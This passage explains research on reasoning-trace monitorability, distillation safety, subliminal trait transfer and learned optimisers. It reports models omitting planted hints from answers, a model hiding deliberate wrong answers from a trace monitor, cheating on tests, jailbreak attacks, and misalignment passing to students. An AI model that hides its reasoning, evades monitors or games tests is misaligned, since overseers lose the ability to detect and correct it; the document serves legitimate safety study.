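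## Whether the written reasoning stays a reliable record

If a model misbehaves only in particular situations, developers can't test for all of them in advance. Reading the model's traces may catch some of what their tests miss. A model that is about to special-case the tests for the school program might write "the tests only use two inputs, so I can return stored answers", which any reader would recognise as cheating. Developers automate this reading with monitors, usually other language models, that search traces for signs of misbehaviour. But a monitor depends on what the model writes, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for writing down its real reasons.

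### Why rewarding the answer leaves the trace free

Let $z$ be the trace and $o$ the final output. If the reward depends only on the output, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,o)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x,z)\big)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets changes the probability of the trace, and the second changes the probability of the answer given the trace. The same reward multiplies both, so the update raises the probability of traces that tend to come before good answers. The formula does not depend on whether a trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

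Suppose the prompt for the school problem includes a note giving the answer, 1,251. In one rollout, the model writes that it will use the number in the note. In another, it writes out the halving and tripling, but would have answered 1,251 whatever it had written. Both rollouts earn a reward of 1, so a KL penalty would preserve the base model's ratio between them, as it would for cheats and honest solutions that earn the same reward. Pretraining text probably contains many more worked solutions than admissions of copying, so the misleading trace would remain more common.

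Rewarding answers constrains the trace when the model needs the trace to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on using traces for safety, points out that language models can do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only by writing it out, so the working for a hard problem has to appear somewhere in the text. But a decision to trust a note or exploit a test may take only a few words, or none. A trace can therefore accurately record a long calculation but omit why the model chose to do it.

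Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe monitoring a model's written reasoning as a transfer problem. Training shapes the reasoning to help the model produce outputs that earn reward, but a monitor uses it to predict how the model will behave. Monitoring works when training happens to preserve the information the monitor needs.

### Three pressures on the trace

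The most direct pressure on the written reasoning comes from rewards computed from the trace itself, such as R1's language and safety rewards. Penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to conceal them. Even a length penalty can remove information that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, then had another model rate its traces from 0 to 4 for how completely and clearly they explained the output. On graduate-level science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The drop is modest, but it happened even though the reward didn't address what the trace should reveal or hide.

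A reward based only on the answer can also change the trace, because the same parameters usually produce both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives an example in which a preference model that rewards good-looking answers may also make the reasoning before them look good. The paper also describes less direct routes. If human raters see the traces, their preferences may enter the reward model. If developers use a monitor to find and fix loopholes over many training runs, the remaining loopholes will tend to be those that models don't mention.

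In distillation, the pressure comes from imitation. The fine-tuning loss covers the teacher's trace as well as its answer, so it trains the student to reproduce the trace whether or not the trace helps it answer. Nearly all the tokens are in the trace, which can run to thousands when the answer needs only a few. When a teacher writes "wait, that total looks too small", the student learns to write such sentences in similar places. It may also learn to check the total, but the loss doesn't require this.

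A trace is evidence of a check only if the model writes about checking more often when it checks than when it doesn't. Suppose a model writes "let me check" in 90% of the cases where a check affects its answer and 10% of the cases where none does. Seeing the phrase then multiplies the odds of a real check by nine. If a student model has learned to write the phrase 90% of the time in both cases, the phrase provides no evidence of a check. Without a test, a reader can't tell which kind of model wrote the phrase.

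Some distilled models give good answers without good reasoning. In a study by Puduppully and colleagues, small models solved most of their hardest problems with traces that all failed a checker. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared one student model before and after distillation on medical reasoning, and found that its answers improved while its individual steps became less factually reliable. Expressions of doubt still helped identify weak steps within a trace, but they didn't reflect the overall loss of reliability.

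The teacher's trace may itself be a justification written after the fact. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two pipelines that differed only in whether the model generating the traces could see the correct answer. Students trained on traces from the model that could see it scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500. Most of the damage came from traces that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. A filter for correct answers can't remove these, because their answers are correct. Telling the generator to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Lower accuracy doesn't prove that a student's written reasoning is less faithful, but a student trained on justifications like these sees few examples of a model finding an answer.

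### Planting a hint

A trace is faithful if it states the considerations that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe all of these, so they add one themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint toward a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the school has 556 students. If the model changes its answer to 556, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. If 40 of 100 answers change to match the hint and 30 of those 40 traces acknowledge it, the model scores 75%.

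Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known early test of reasoning models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), it found that the models failed to acknowledge in their extended thinking that hints had influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that results from such tests varied widely with the model and the type of hint.

*Lie to Me* repeated the test on newer open models, and also counted how often the final answer, as distinct from the trace, acknowledged the hint:

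| Model | Acknowledged in the trace | Acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

For the last three models, someone who read only the answers would almost never learn about the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests a cause that fits the policy gradient above. A model rewarded only for correct answers may omit the hint from the answer, where it could look suspicious, but keep it in the trace, where it helps with the reasoning.

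The high figures for traces offer limited reassurance because a trace can mention a hint without showing that the hint decided the answer, and judges disagree about what counts as faithful. In *Lie to Me*, a Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7% of cases faithful overall, while a cheaper automated pipeline rated 82.6% faithful. The gap was largest, at 43 points, for hints in which the user suggests an answer. Scores from studies with different judges therefore can't show whether models have become more faithful since 2025.

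Testing one model repeatedly during training avoids part of this problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model with RL on arithmetic problems whose prompts contained a hint that was usually right. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often but rarely mentioned them. Overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, about what following the hint would give, so accuracy alone didn't show whether the model was solving the problems. One of the paper's changes to training made hint use more visible and improved accuracy when the hint was wrong.

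Tests with planted hints check for only one kind of omission. A trace might also continue after the model has settled on an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites experiments in which probes of internal activations showed models committing to an answer early in the trace. It also cites a study that found the text had less and less influence on the answer after the first 70% to 85% of the trace.

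### Distilled models compared with other reasoning models

The argument from imitation implies that distilled models should depend less on their traces. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found instead that models distilled from R1 relied on their traces more than other reasoning models and instruction-tuned models did. Their confidence in the answer also tended to rise steadily over the trace. The paper suggests that the distilled models learned usable procedures from R1's traces, and that they faced less pressure to write what people like to read because they had no further training on human preferences.

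This is evidence against the idea that students only learn how reasoning looks, but a student can rely on its trace even when the trace is incomplete. It could need every step of its arithmetic and still leave out the hint that made it choose one method over another. The comparison also covers only one family of students, on tasks that call for looser reasoning than mathematics, so it doesn't settle the question for distilled models in general. Each student needs its own tests, even if its teacher scored well on them.

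### Changing a trace on request

Deliberately shaping a trace would be a worse problem than omitting a hint by habit. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from OpenAI and several universities, reported a test of whether models can do this when asked. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from established benchmarks and added an instruction about the trace to each, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. They scored models by the share of traces that complied.

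The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Business Standard reports that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of the highest. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more RL. In a version of Olmo-3-7B trained by RL on mathematics, control fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

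OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but acknowledged that following instructions about lowercase letters is only a proxy for what a misaligned model might do. A low score also doesn't show that training has left the reasoning unchanged. Training had changed which language R1 reasons in, yet R1 almost never managed to change its reasoning on request.

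### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, the reassuring result no longer held for OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model's monitorability has decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements, some of them by the UK AI Security Institute:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
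|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that follow an instruction about the trace | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The institute's own test of such instructions | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on mathematics problems without a trace | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row matters because a monitor can't check reasoning that the model doesn't need to write down. The institute warns that this figure may be too high if Astra was trained on some of the problems. It didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

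OpenAI tested monitoring directly by having a second model answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a change in the prompt had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor's score falls if it misses real cases or raises false alarms. When the monitor could see only the traces, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty, and it narrowed when the traces were longer. The gap remained in two test environments, where the planted change shifted Astra's answers but the trace gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. Hint tests detect the same failure.

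The results were worse when OpenAI told the models to avoid detection. In one test, both models followed instructions to answer questions wrongly. A monitor reading the traces caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In another test, Astra wrote less and became harder to catch just from learning that a monitor was reading its traces. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every case in that test.

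OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and argues that the danger is largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary posted on the web forum LessWrong, objects that a model can write down only the innocent parts of a harmful plan, which would still help with the plan without giving it away. The objection is sound, so the limit on how much a model can reason without writing doesn't set a firm limit on what it could do undetected.

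The cause of the decline is also in dispute. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant rewards acted directly on the traces and "quite confident" that architecture changes don't explain the increased control. It found that control rose along with the ability to work without a trace. The commentary accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline, but argues that the drop is too large to fit earlier trends. It notes that RL reduced control in the March study but increased it in Astra, and suggests that newer pretraining data may contain many descriptions of companies monitoring traces. OpenAI is still investigating, and the published evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

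Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that reuses some of its layers to allow more computation before each written token. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until the reasoning became completely opaque.

OpenAI considered the release acceptable because, it says, Astra respects safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. As the commentary notes, some of the evidence for this comes from reading Astra's traces. That evidence is weaker if Astra reveals less in them, though evidence from its actions is not affected.

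### Keeping graders away from the trace

OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning traces of its frontier models. Monitors may read the traces during training, but their verdicts shouldn't affect the reward. The purpose is to keep one source of evidence that hasn't been trained to satisfy whoever reads it.

Keeping monitors of the reasoning out of the reward has drawbacks. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by the stronger model o3-mini from its traces, and that adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents when the optimisation was light. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* adds that supervising traces could help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, where rewarding only the output provides a weak signal.

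Companies have also broken the rule by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, collects several cases at Anthropic. In the largest recent case, a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding it.

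OpenAI also graded some traces by accident, and its own investigation concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused. These lapses matter even if they did little damage, because outsiders judging how far to trust a trace have to rely on the company's account of what its reward function had access to.

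If OpenAI is right that it put no significant pressure on Astra's traces, then keeping graders away from them isn't enough to preserve monitorability. Anwar and colleagues propose training for it directly, without a monitor. They sample $n$ traces and outputs for each prompt. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after trace $k$, the reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}$$

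where $\bar p_i$ is the average of $p_{ik}$ over all $n$ traces and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the output. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the others. Suppose one of four traces announces a special-casing program, which has a probability of 0.8 after that trace and 0.05 after each of the other three. The average is 0.2375, and the logarithm is log(0.8/0.2375), about 1.21. If all four traces look like ordinary problem-solving and the program has a probability of 0.2 after each, the logarithm is zero. A silent cheat therefore earns nothing from this reward. A second term penalises changes in which outputs follow a given trace, which makes it costly for the model to develop a private code.

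When Anwar and colleagues applied this method to the GPT-OSS-120B model they had trained to reason briefly, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered 24% of the lost monitorability. The method does apply optimization pressure to the trace, but no judge decides which thoughts are bad, so training doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade. The researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its traces.

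## What a student inherits from its teacher and what it loses

Developers also train other models on traces. A student can learn more from these traces than the skill its developer wanted, and it can lack protections that its teacher had. For example, a base model trained only on mathematics solutions gets no practice at refusing dangerous requests.

### Distilled models and ordinary assistants

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with instruct models, meaning ordinary instruction-tuned assistants. These are some of the group averages, in percent:

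| Measure | Instruct | Fine-tuned on traces | RL | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity when continuing a provocative text | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Responses that endorse a stereotype | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct judgements of simple moral scenarios | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals to judge those scenarios | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Refusals to answer questions about events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

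The distilled models produced only slightly more toxic text than the instruct models but endorsed stereotypes about twice as often. They refused to judge almost a third of the moral scenarios, yet seldom declined questions about events too recent for them to know. However, when a prompt contained people's personal details and examples of an assistant disclosing them, the distilled models leaked the requested detail 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the instruct models. The largest gap was in resistance to harmful requests, which the paper's summary puts at 80% for the instruct models and 20% for the distilled models.

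The groups in the column headings overlap, so they don't cleanly separate training methods. The second group and the distilled models both learned by off-policy distillation, the former from about 1,000 of R1's traces and the latter from DeepSeek's set of about 800,000 examples. One of the RL models, DeepScaleR, started from a distilled R1 student. The results also don't show that distillation erased the R1 students' safety training, because DeepSeek built the students in this comparison from base models, which had never been assistants. The figures are better evidence of what a user gets by choosing a distilled model over an ordinary assistant.

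Kini and colleagues suggest that large changes in a model's output distribution accompany large losses in trustworthiness, but their own figures fit this only loosely, and a large change may be harmless. On the toxicity prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled and RL models differed from the instruct model by about the same amount (KL divergences of 357 and 346). But average toxicity rose by less than 3 points in the distilled group and by almost 14 in the RL group.

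### Refusals that made students easier to misuse

Training on a safe teacher's refusals would seem to be an obvious remedy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with about 28,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, in ten languages. OpenAI's o1-mini answered them, and the researchers fine-tuned three instruct models on its answers, without traces. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe responses 3.1% of the time. All three students got worse:

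| Student | Unsafe responses before | After | School mathematics before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

Llama's increase in unsafe responses could be chance, but the other two increases held up over repeated runs. A judging model classed about a third of o1-mini's responses as borderline because they discussed a sensitive subject with care instead of refusing. A small student may learn from these to engage with such requests without learning where o1-mini would stop. Removing the borderline responses reduced the damage, and in some cases reversed it, but the loss in mathematics remained. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the narrow training overwrote some of what the students already knew, which would explain the lower mathematics scores.

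Adding traces doesn't fully solve the problem. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, gave teacher reasoning models written safety policies, had them reason about harmful requests, and fine-tuned students on the traces without the policies. Larger teachers were safer but did not reliably produce safer students. When a student responded unsafely, its token probabilities were closer to those of the original model before fine-tuning than when it responded safely. This suggests that much of the remaining unsafe behaviour came from the original model rather than from the teacher.

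They used this pattern to pick, from eight responses, the one whose internal activations least resembled the original model's. Successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, and the method still helped after a further round of RL. But it cut scores by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

### Safety data written by the student

If another model's refusals suit a student poorly, the student can be trained on refusals it writes itself. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) began each harmful prompt with an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. The model wrote a trace and a refusal, and a separate safety classifier filtered out any response it labelled unsafe. The model also answered harmless prompts without the instruction. The researchers then removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model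 on the responses that had passed.

A short formula explains why this should disturb the model less than a teacher's data would. Let $p$ be the student's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the probability that a response passes the classifier, and $p^+$ the student's distribution over passing responses alone. For any training target $r$ made up only of passing responses,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

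The first term is the part that refusing more often makes unavoidable. The second is zero only if the different refusals occur in the same proportions as among the student's own refusals.

Suppose a student complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, explains the danger 15% of the time and gives a short apology 5% of the time. Keeping only its refusals gives 75% explanations and 25% apologies. The KL divergence from the original student is then −log 0.2, about 1.61, the minimum for a model that always refuses. A teacher that explains 25% of the time and apologises 75% of the time is just as safe, but imitating it gives a divergence of 2.16. In practice, ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse also changes the mix of refusals, so the method gets close to the minimum only if that change is small.

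Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with SafeChain, a method that trains on safe responses and traces from the full-size R1. Their failure rate averages the share of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the share of harmless requests refused on a fourth:

| Model | Failures before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | Reasoning before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.2 | 45.8 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 57.3 |
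| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 29.5 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.1 | 33.7 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 29.4 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 |

R1's data made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe, and o1-mini's refusals had a similar effect on other students. External teachers can still do better on safety. STAR-1, a method that uses 1,000 selected examples from a larger model, lowered the failure rate of R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 13.6%, though its reasoning score fell to 64.5%.

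For the larger R1 students, the refusals worked better when they included their reasoning traces. When Lee and colleagues removed the traces, the 7-billion-parameter student's failure rate rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, but the rate for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell slightly.

The safety gains may be somewhat overstated, because Llama Guard 3 classifiers both filtered the training data and scored the three tests of harmful responses. A student could have learned to satisfy their particular judgements. Even after ThinkSafe training, the smallest R1 student gave harmful responses to 74% of the prompts in one benchmark. The method also relies on the student already knowing what is harmful, and a base model may not.

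Lee and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation on Qwen3-0.6B, where the teacher was a copy of the same model given the instruction to refuse. This method had a failure rate of 28.9%, compared with 29.7% for ThinkSafe and 37.0% for GRPO with a safety reward. But it took 37 hours of training, while ThinkSafe took about three hours, including the time to generate the data.

### Safety that survives later training

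A model that refuses harmful requests today may stop refusing after someone fine-tunes it on something harmless. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to make refusals last by using a teacher that had learned about safety during pretraining. Its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safe text, refusals and educational articles before training on them. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned each finished model on school mathematics and measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after:

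| Model | Attacks that succeed before | After | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher, with safety post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Student, on-policy distillation from an ordinary post-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

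All the distilled students looked safe before the mathematics training, but only on-policy distillation from the safety-pretrained teacher gave lasting protection. A safety test is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave after further fine-tuning. The student trained this way also avoided its teacher's poor general accuracy. Shang and colleagues attribute the protection to the teacher correcting harmful continuations that the student would have written. Their off-policy comparison also used forward instead of reverse KL, so the source of the text may not account for the whole difference.

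The protection has limits. With Llama-3-8B, a larger student from another family, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time after the mathematics training, compared with 16.7% for safety post-training alone. When at least 20% of the later training data was harmful, the smaller student's advantage disappeared. The study used only one safety-pretrained teacher.

In a related experiment, the teacher had never learned certain hazardous biology because its developers had removed it from the pretraining data. They distilled this teacher into a student that did know the material. The student scored 31.3% on a test of the hazardous knowledge and 32.0% after later fine-tuning. With a standard method for removing knowledge, the score started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3% after fine-tuning. Distillation made the removal more durable but reduced general accuracy somewhat.

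### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait. A developer who inspects training data for bad behaviour could therefore miss something the student will learn from it.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls. They asked this teacher to continue lists of numbers, and kept only replies that consisted of numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 nano, without the prompt, on 10,000 of these replies. This student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

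Misalignment spreads the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned (emergent misalignment), and then had it write numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost 10% of the time, against less than 1% for students trained on ordinary numbers. Reasoning traces for school mathematics problems also transmitted misalignment, even after the researchers filtered out wrong answers and traces that looked misaligned.

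The paper explains the effect with a theorem about models that start from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. Its core is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss $L$, for instance a loss that is low when the model likes owls. Its parameters change by $\Delta_T = -\eta \nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on some inputs $x$. This changes its parameters by approximately

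$$\Delta_S = a\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right] \Delta_T$$

where $a$ is a positive step size and $J(x)$ describes how the outputs for $x$ respond to each parameter. Multiplying by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = a\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert J(x)\, \Delta_T \rVert^2\right] \geq 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Because the teacher's step reduced $L$, a small enough step by the student also reduces $L$ or, at worst, leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the inputs are, for example, lists of numbers that have nothing to do with $L$.

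In a toy model with two parameters, the tendency to write high numbers is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and the liking for owls is $\theta_1$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $\theta_1$ by 1, so the teacher also writes higher numbers. When a student with the same starting parameters is trained to match those numbers, gradient descent raises both its parameters by 0.5, so its liking for owls also rises by 0.5. If the liking for owls were $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ instead, the same training on numbers would leave it unchanged.

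The experiments mostly fit this account. Traits passed between copies of one model but generally failed to pass between models with different starting points, such as GPT-4.1 nano and a Qwen model. In another experiment, a small image classifier was trained on images of pure noise to imitate teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. It learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy, though only if it had started from the same parameters as its teacher. But the theorem covers a single small step and doesn't predict how strongly a trait will transfer over thousands of steps.

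*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a small share of the tokens, where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Excluding these tokens from the loss mostly stopped the transfer. Small changes to the data, such as paraphrasing the prompts, often suppressed it too. Hidden transfer may therefore be fragile, but a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can't easily find these tokens.

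DeepSeek's Dev3 met the theorem's condition that student and teacher share a starting point, because it learned from traces written by Dev2 and both began as DeepSeek-V3-Base. The smaller students distilled from R1 started as Qwen and Llama models, so the theorem gives no reason to expect hidden transfer from R1 to them. They could still learn any habit visible in R1's traces.

The derivation also doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it should apply to on-policy distillation as long as the two models began with the same parameters and remain close. The teachers that seem to work best for this method are often RL-trained versions of the student's starting model. If so, a closely related teacher would pass on both useful skills and unwanted traits more easily. This follows from the theorem only for small steps, so a long training run could behave differently.

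### Removing every cheat

A filter can also fail when the trace openly shows the problem. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) used a system prompt that encouraged a model to cheat on programming problems. They discarded every response that cheated, removed the system prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The model then cheated more often than before.

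The retained traces still contained more discussion than usual of the tests and how to exploit them. In a trace for the school program, the teacher might consider returning stored answers for the two test inputs, then decide to divide by the share instead. The finished program is correct, so a filter that checks the code keeps the trace. The student learns to consider the exploit without the encouragement the teacher had needed, and on another problem it may exploit the tests.

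This is close to the reverse of inoculation prompting, where the prompt gives the model a reason for the cheating it learns. Here, the developer deletes the reason and trains the model to think about cheating without it. Filtering the traces as well would remove many such examples, but it could favor traces that don't mention the exploit, which would make the student harder to monitor.

### Capability without safeguards

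Some of a teacher's protections can't pass to a student. A company may run classifiers that block dangerous requests, or suspend accounts that misuse its model. These protections are separate from the model's own behaviour, so a student trained on the model's answers doesn't inherit them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that copying a frontier model's core abilities without its safety measures increases the risk of misuse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, points out that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may still learn skills that help an attacker.

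OpenAI tested how much the hidden traces add by training two copies of the same pretrained student on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy was trained only on what a user normally sees, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other was trained on the exact traces. After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further RL, it led only at the highest level of compute tested and fell behind at lower levels, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this was the compute available while the models were answering.

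Imitating full traces may have taught the student to reason at length, which would help only when it had enough room to finish. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The result supports this at high compute, but also suggests that RL can make up for missing traces when compute is limited. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping its traces private, and independent replication would make the conclusion more secure.

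Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has strong abilities but weak safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested it in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it helped with offensive cyber operations without resistance. But it scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. The tests couldn't show whether any of Kimi K3's ability came from those models.

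That question is part of a wider dispute over unauthorised distillation. In September, three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a large scale, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed a July attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were central to the campaign, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. China has rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies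 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Independent evidence of distillation is suggestive at most. Researchers found that Kimi K3's reasoning on certain prompts closely resembled that of American models, but cautioned that this "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. Models can also resemble each other because they trained on similar public text. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development and warned that restricting it would disadvantage the United States.

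Technical defences have limits too. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, new safeguards cut the success rate of one kind of attempt to recover hidden reasoning from 54.0% to 0.2%. But the company still has to show customers its models' answers, and the student that learned without exact traces could learn from those answers. The American agencies suggest that providers vary their responses to suspected distillers or limit the depth of reasoning in them, but this would also worsen service for any legitimate customer mistaken for a distiller.

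## How training could produce a model with its own objective

Training might produce a model that has a lasting goal and behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves that goal. This is a further worry because a model can cheat on tests, leave its reasons out of its traces and pass bad habits to a student without working towards any such goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the terms used to discuss this possibility.

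### Learned optimisers

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because although a person searched for a design that would keep water in the bottle, the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Whether a neural network is an optimiser likewise depends on the computation it performs, so we can't tell from its results alone.

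In training, gradient descent is the base optimiser, and the loss or reward is its base objective. If the trained network also searches over possible outputs, it is a learned optimiser (the paper's term is "mesa-optimizer"). It chooses between outputs using an internal objective that nobody wrote. Training keeps an internal objective that leads to good scores on the training tasks, whether or not it would lead to good scores on other tasks.

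Suppose RL rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, the one that seeks red things will go to the box, as skilfully as it reached doors in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this a failure of inner alignment, meaning the internal objective doesn't match the reward. In a failure of outer alignment, the reward doesn't match what the designers wanted, as when a program passes the tests by special-casing them.

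### When learned search is useful

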